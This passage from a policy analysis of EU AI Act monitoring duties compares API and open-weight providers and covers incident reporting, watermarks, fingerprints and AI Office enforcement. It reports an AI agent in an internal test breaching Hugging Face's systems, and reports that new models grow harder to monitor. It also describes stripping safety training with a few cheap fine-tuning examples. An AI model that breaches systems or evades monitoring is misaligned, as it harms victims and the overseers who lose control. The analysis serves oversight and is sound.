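The most important decision about an open-weight model therefore comes before publication. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model. One of its examples is staged access, which can mean opening an API to vetted users first, expanding access as monitoring results come in, or "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A provider could run an API for six months, closing accounts where necessary, and study the logs before deciding whether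 to publish the weights. The trial would not show everything people might do after retraining the model themselves.

### Tracking and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
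| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider must report an incident even if it only suspects that a causal link is reasonably likely. It must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

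In the hospital attack described at the start, an API provider might find the attacker's requests in its logs. An open-weight provider might never learn which model the attacker used, in which case the two-day period would never begin. It must still look for incidents. Signatories must consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5. They must also review sources such as police reports, the media and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies where to report incidents, neither of which requires access to traffic.

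The final report must include an analysis of the causes, covering the inputs the attacker used and any safeguards that failed. Providers supply this information "to the best of their knowledge" and note what is missing. An open-weight provider that doesn't know the attacker's inputs can therefore comply without reporting them, though its report will be less useful for preventing the next attack.

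### The same model through an API and as weights

Suppose two Signatories, companies A and B, have each trained effectively the same model, which is in the systemic-risk tier. A offers it only through an API it runs itself, while B publishes the weights and offers no service of its own.

| Task | Company A: API | Company B: weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Observe use | Can analyse requests, answers and hidden reasoning, within its contracts and privacy law | Can search forums, malware and repositories, and test published variants |
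| Hear from others | Can run feedback forms, reporting channels and bug bounties | Can do the same |
| Give evaluators access | Provides free accounts, including for the version with the fewest safeguards | Points to the weights and arranges access to any less restricted version it has kept |
| Stop misuse after finding an unacceptable risk | Can close accounts, add filters, restrict access or switch the model off | Can remove its download page and ask other hosts to do so |
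| Correct the model | Can replace it for every customer | Can publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Limit the damage | Can warn likely victims and share defensive tools | Can do the same |

Suppose that criminals start using the model to break into hospital networks. A notices similar requests from 30 accounts, closes the accounts and blocks such requests from other customers. B finds a modified version without safeguards on a public repository and persuades the host to delete it. Anyone who downloaded that version can still use it, so B's most useful remaining step may be to tell hospitals and security companies what to look for.

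Both companies must reassess the risk and update their Model Reports if the attacks materially undermine their earlier reasoning. Because incidents involving a similar model also count, A should consider attacks carried out with B's weights even if it finds nothing unusual in its own logs.

B's one advantage is that outsiders can examine its model in detail without asking for permission. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users who fine-tune a model can weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. B or independent researchers could test the most popular published variants for this problem, but they would miss variants that people keep private.

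### What remained of the second draft

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from licensees | Providers enforce licences that require reporting | A recital stresses cooperation, which may include agreements to share information |
| Logging by API providers | Encouraged | One of eleven methods to take into account |
| Numerical targets for monitoring | Three | None |
| Monitoring open-source models after retirement | Continues | No express duty |
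| Tracing AI agents built from the model | Providers consider investing in it | No duty, though identifying models is an example of a safeguard |

The final Code is slightly firmer on logging than the third draft because it drops the proviso about technical, legal and commercial feasibility. A company can still decide against logging if other methods are adequate. That would be hard to justify for an API model at risk of serious misuse, since reporting channels depend on someone noticing the misuse and reporting it.

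### A duty with no fixed minimum

Signatories no longer have to make customers run tests or send reports, which is much of what industry critics of the second draft wanted. This weakens the objection that the Code imposes duties on downstream companies without a legal basis. But Signatories must monitor their own AI systems and give evaluators access, so they cannot simply wait for reports from those companies, as one industry paper had proposed.

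Open-weight providers are not exempt, but they do not have to trace copies. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a duty to trace copies would probably have had the side effects on users that worried the drafters from the start. Providers can still do a lot of monitoring with the eight methods that need no traffic.

The weakness is that "appropriate" has no fixed minimum. One open-weight Signatory might employ ten people to search forums and test modified versions, while another sets up an email address for complaints, and both could call their monitoring appropriate. The deadlines for reporting incidents also depend on what a provider knows, so a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report. The glossary gives the AI Office grounds to object, but the Office needs enough experts to judge each case. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's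 chairs and vice-chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for continuing guidance on how to comply. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years.

Özcan and colleagues, who favour tighter conditions on open releases, read the final Code as encouraging open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is hard afterwards. This fairly describes where such developers can achieve most, but Measure 3.5 still applies to them in full.

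Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can mitigate the risks. Measure 4.2 comes close to this, since a Signatory may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. However, each Signatory writes its own criteria, so A could judge the shared model too dangerous to publish as weights while B publishes it.

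## What monitoring has achieved since August 2025

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, long enough to test some of the claims companies and campaigners made during the drafting. Providers that can read their own logs have caught serious misuse and published accounts of it. Much less has been published about the use of downloaded weights, and developers have put more effort into making models safer before release.

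### Who signed and who did not

The Commission's first list of Signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Mistral and OpenAI publish the weights of some models, although the smaller ones fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, much as industry critics had said of the drafts. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but it has the same monitoring commitments as full signatories because that chapter contains both Measure 3.5 and the deadlines for reporting incidents.

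No Chinese developer was on the first list, although Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Like Meta, they remain bound by Article 55 for any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market. Outside the Code, Z.AI worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to write the most detailed recent guide to managing the risks of open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guide cites the Code's duties on testing and incident reporting as part of the foundation of a developer's internal governance.

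### Campaigns that providers caught

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

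One industry paper on the second draft had argued that providers need only investigate reports from the companies that build or use AI systems. That would probably not have worked here, since the customers were the culprits. OpenAI could find the forged documents in its own logs, but someone had to check the outlets and the official denials to learn what became of them. An open-weight provider could also make those checks, if it had any reason to connect the articles with its model.

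In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported noticing suspicious use of its coding tool in September 2025 and tracing it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had attacked about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims. The case also weakens CDT Europe's argument from the first consultation that there was little clear evidence of models adding to the risk of cyberattacks.

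In both cases, the company monitored under good conditions, because it ran the product as well as the model. Neither case shows how much misuse the company missed, since if a provider bans 50 accounts, its report would look the same whether it had found nearly all the offenders or one in a hundred.

### What the logs leave out

Some business customers buy access on the condition that the provider keeps no record of their requests. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't review past requests when the police name a suspect three months later, and it will struggle to connect harmless-looking requests made a week apart.

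Even full logs lack context about who is using a model and why. The hackers in Anthropic's case claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split their attack into small tasks that each looked like ordinary testing. Anthropic recognised the pattern only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. A security company that really was testing a client's network would have sent many of the same requests. Analysing behaviour before reading content, as CDT Europe suggests, can't settle whether the client agreed to the test.

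Banned users can also switch to downloaded models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without supervised alternatives moves activity to places where nobody can audit it. The evidence for this shift is mostly indirect. Gomes cites AI chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but neither shows criminals switching from an API to a private copy of a model.

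Switching to an open-weight model also takes resources. Tse and colleagues note that the largest ones need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A state-backed team could manage this easily, but a lone fraudster would probably have to use a smaller model. API monitoring may therefore work best against the people with the fewest resources.

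### Four ways to trace released weights

The second draft encouraged providers to invest in tracing techniques. Two years later, Tse and colleagues still call monitoring of open-weight models "methodologically underdeveloped" and say that Meta acknowledges the gap in its own safety framework.

**Watermarks** leave a statistical pattern in what a model writes. For example, a secret key might mark half of the vocabulary as favoured for each word, and the watermarked model might use favoured words 70% of the time, compared with about 50% in ordinary text. A 200-word text would then contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts. A ten-word message would contain about seven instead of five, but about one in six ordinary messages of that length would contain at least seven by chance.

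An API provider can add the watermark on its own servers, where customers cannot switch it off. Anyone who has a model's weights controls the software that picks each word, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the watermark into the model itself. Users can still remove it, deliberately or by accident. Gloaguen and colleagues found in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that existing watermarks were not durable under common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models and compressing the weights.

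**Fingerprints** identify the model rather than its output. A developer can train the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question, then ask that question to any chatbot that might be built on the model. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to infer whether one model descends from the other. The first method requires access to the chatbot, and the second requires access to both sets of weights. An attacker who runs the model offline to write malware gives investigators access to neither the chatbot nor its weights. Even when a fingerprint matches, it does not identify the user.

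**Scans of hosted derivatives** look for modified versions of models on public repositories. Researchers have proposed a searchable atlas that maps which models descend from which. The number of models makes scanning difficult, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Labels are also unreliable, because people who upload a modified model often omit the original's restrictions on use.

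Scans miss every private copy, but they may find the copies that matter most to unskilled users. Tse and colleagues point out that such users don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the modified model. If the host deletes that model quickly, fewer people will get it, although the team will still have its own copy.

**Inference from API abuse** means studying misuse of comparable hosted models and assuming that people misuse downloaded ones in similar ways. If criminals keep asking an API for help with forged invoices, the developer of a similar open-weight model can reasonably warn banks about such forgeries. The developer learns what kinds of misuse to expect, but nothing about particular incidents or how common the misuse is.

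Tse and colleagues conclude that indirect methods such as these last two can reveal some classes of misuse but do not close the visibility gap. They give no detection rates for any technique. The providers who told the drafters that they had "no way" of monitoring open models have therefore been mostly right so far about private use.

There are more measurements of how easily people can remove safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could do the same in minutes. Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it.

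The $0.20 experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so API models are also vulnerable. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, though, OpenAI can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or delete the altered model.

### Removing the danger before release

If a developer can't see misuse and users can remove its safeguards in minutes, its remaining option is to release a model that is less useful to criminals. The most durable method at present is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The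 filtering did not reduce their abilities in other subjects.

Moonshot applied the idea to a frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The rest remained in the weights that Moonshot released on 4 November.

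Programming and hacking draw on much the same knowledge, which may be why the effect was modest. A model that can find bugs to fix them can already do much of what an attacker does. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate out in biology, though the limits described by Tse and colleagues apply there too. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or lets it look up, and researchers do not yet know reliably which training texts produce which abilities.

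Before releasing a model's weights, developers can also test how dangerous others could make it. In 2025, OpenAI trained a gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and the company released the gpt-oss weights. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests for open-weight releases and want developers to set lower danger thresholds for them than for API models.

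A third approach is to delay releasing the weights. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This closely resembles the staged access that Measure 5.1 of the Code gives as an example.

These measures can replace some monitoring, as Brundage and Ball hoped, but a developer cannot use them to check whether its guesses were right. Small increases in risk can also add up over several releases, even when each increase looks acceptable, and a developer that learns nothing from one release will have little basis for judging the next.

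### How regulators heard about the incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face publicly disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

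*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a subsequent security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

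Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say that the Act's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. Monitoring customers would not have helped in July, because no customer was involved.

If the attacker had been a stranger running downloaded weights, Hugging Face could still have announced the breach, but no provider would have come forward five days later. Regulators therefore depend heavily on victims and security researchers for information about open-weight models.

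The AI Office has also opened a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers and a channel through which downstream companies can report a model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both are more likely to produce evidence about a provider's conduct than about an anonymous user's.

### The AI Office's first questions

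The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and restrict a model's availability. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 101, the same maximum applies to a provider that fails to comply with a request for information, so a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

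The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission has not named the companies. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

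The Commission asked leading developers how they monitor the use of their models after release, what access they give outside evaluators and how they follow up the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the requests covered "monitoring how models are used". The AI Office is therefore treating monitoring as part of Article 55.

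None of these accounts mentions a question specifically about open weights. Some recipients may well publish weights, since the list includes recipients in Asia, and a general question about monitoring would apply to them too. The Commission has not published any answers, but those from open-weight providers could be the first detailed evidence of what such providers consider "appropriate" under the Code, or sufficient outside it.

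The Commission has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the advantage of API providers could shrink, because a complete log is less useful when it no longer reliably shows what a model is doing.

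The AI Office will need staff to check the answers. Before the new powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in that unit. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

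To evaluate an API model, the Commission can demand access through an API, to the source code or to the weights, under implementing rules published on EUR-Lex. With an open-weight model, it can download the weights and run its own tests. Neither kind of testing shows how other people have used the model. For that, the Commission would have to request logs, which a developer that only publishes weights does not have.
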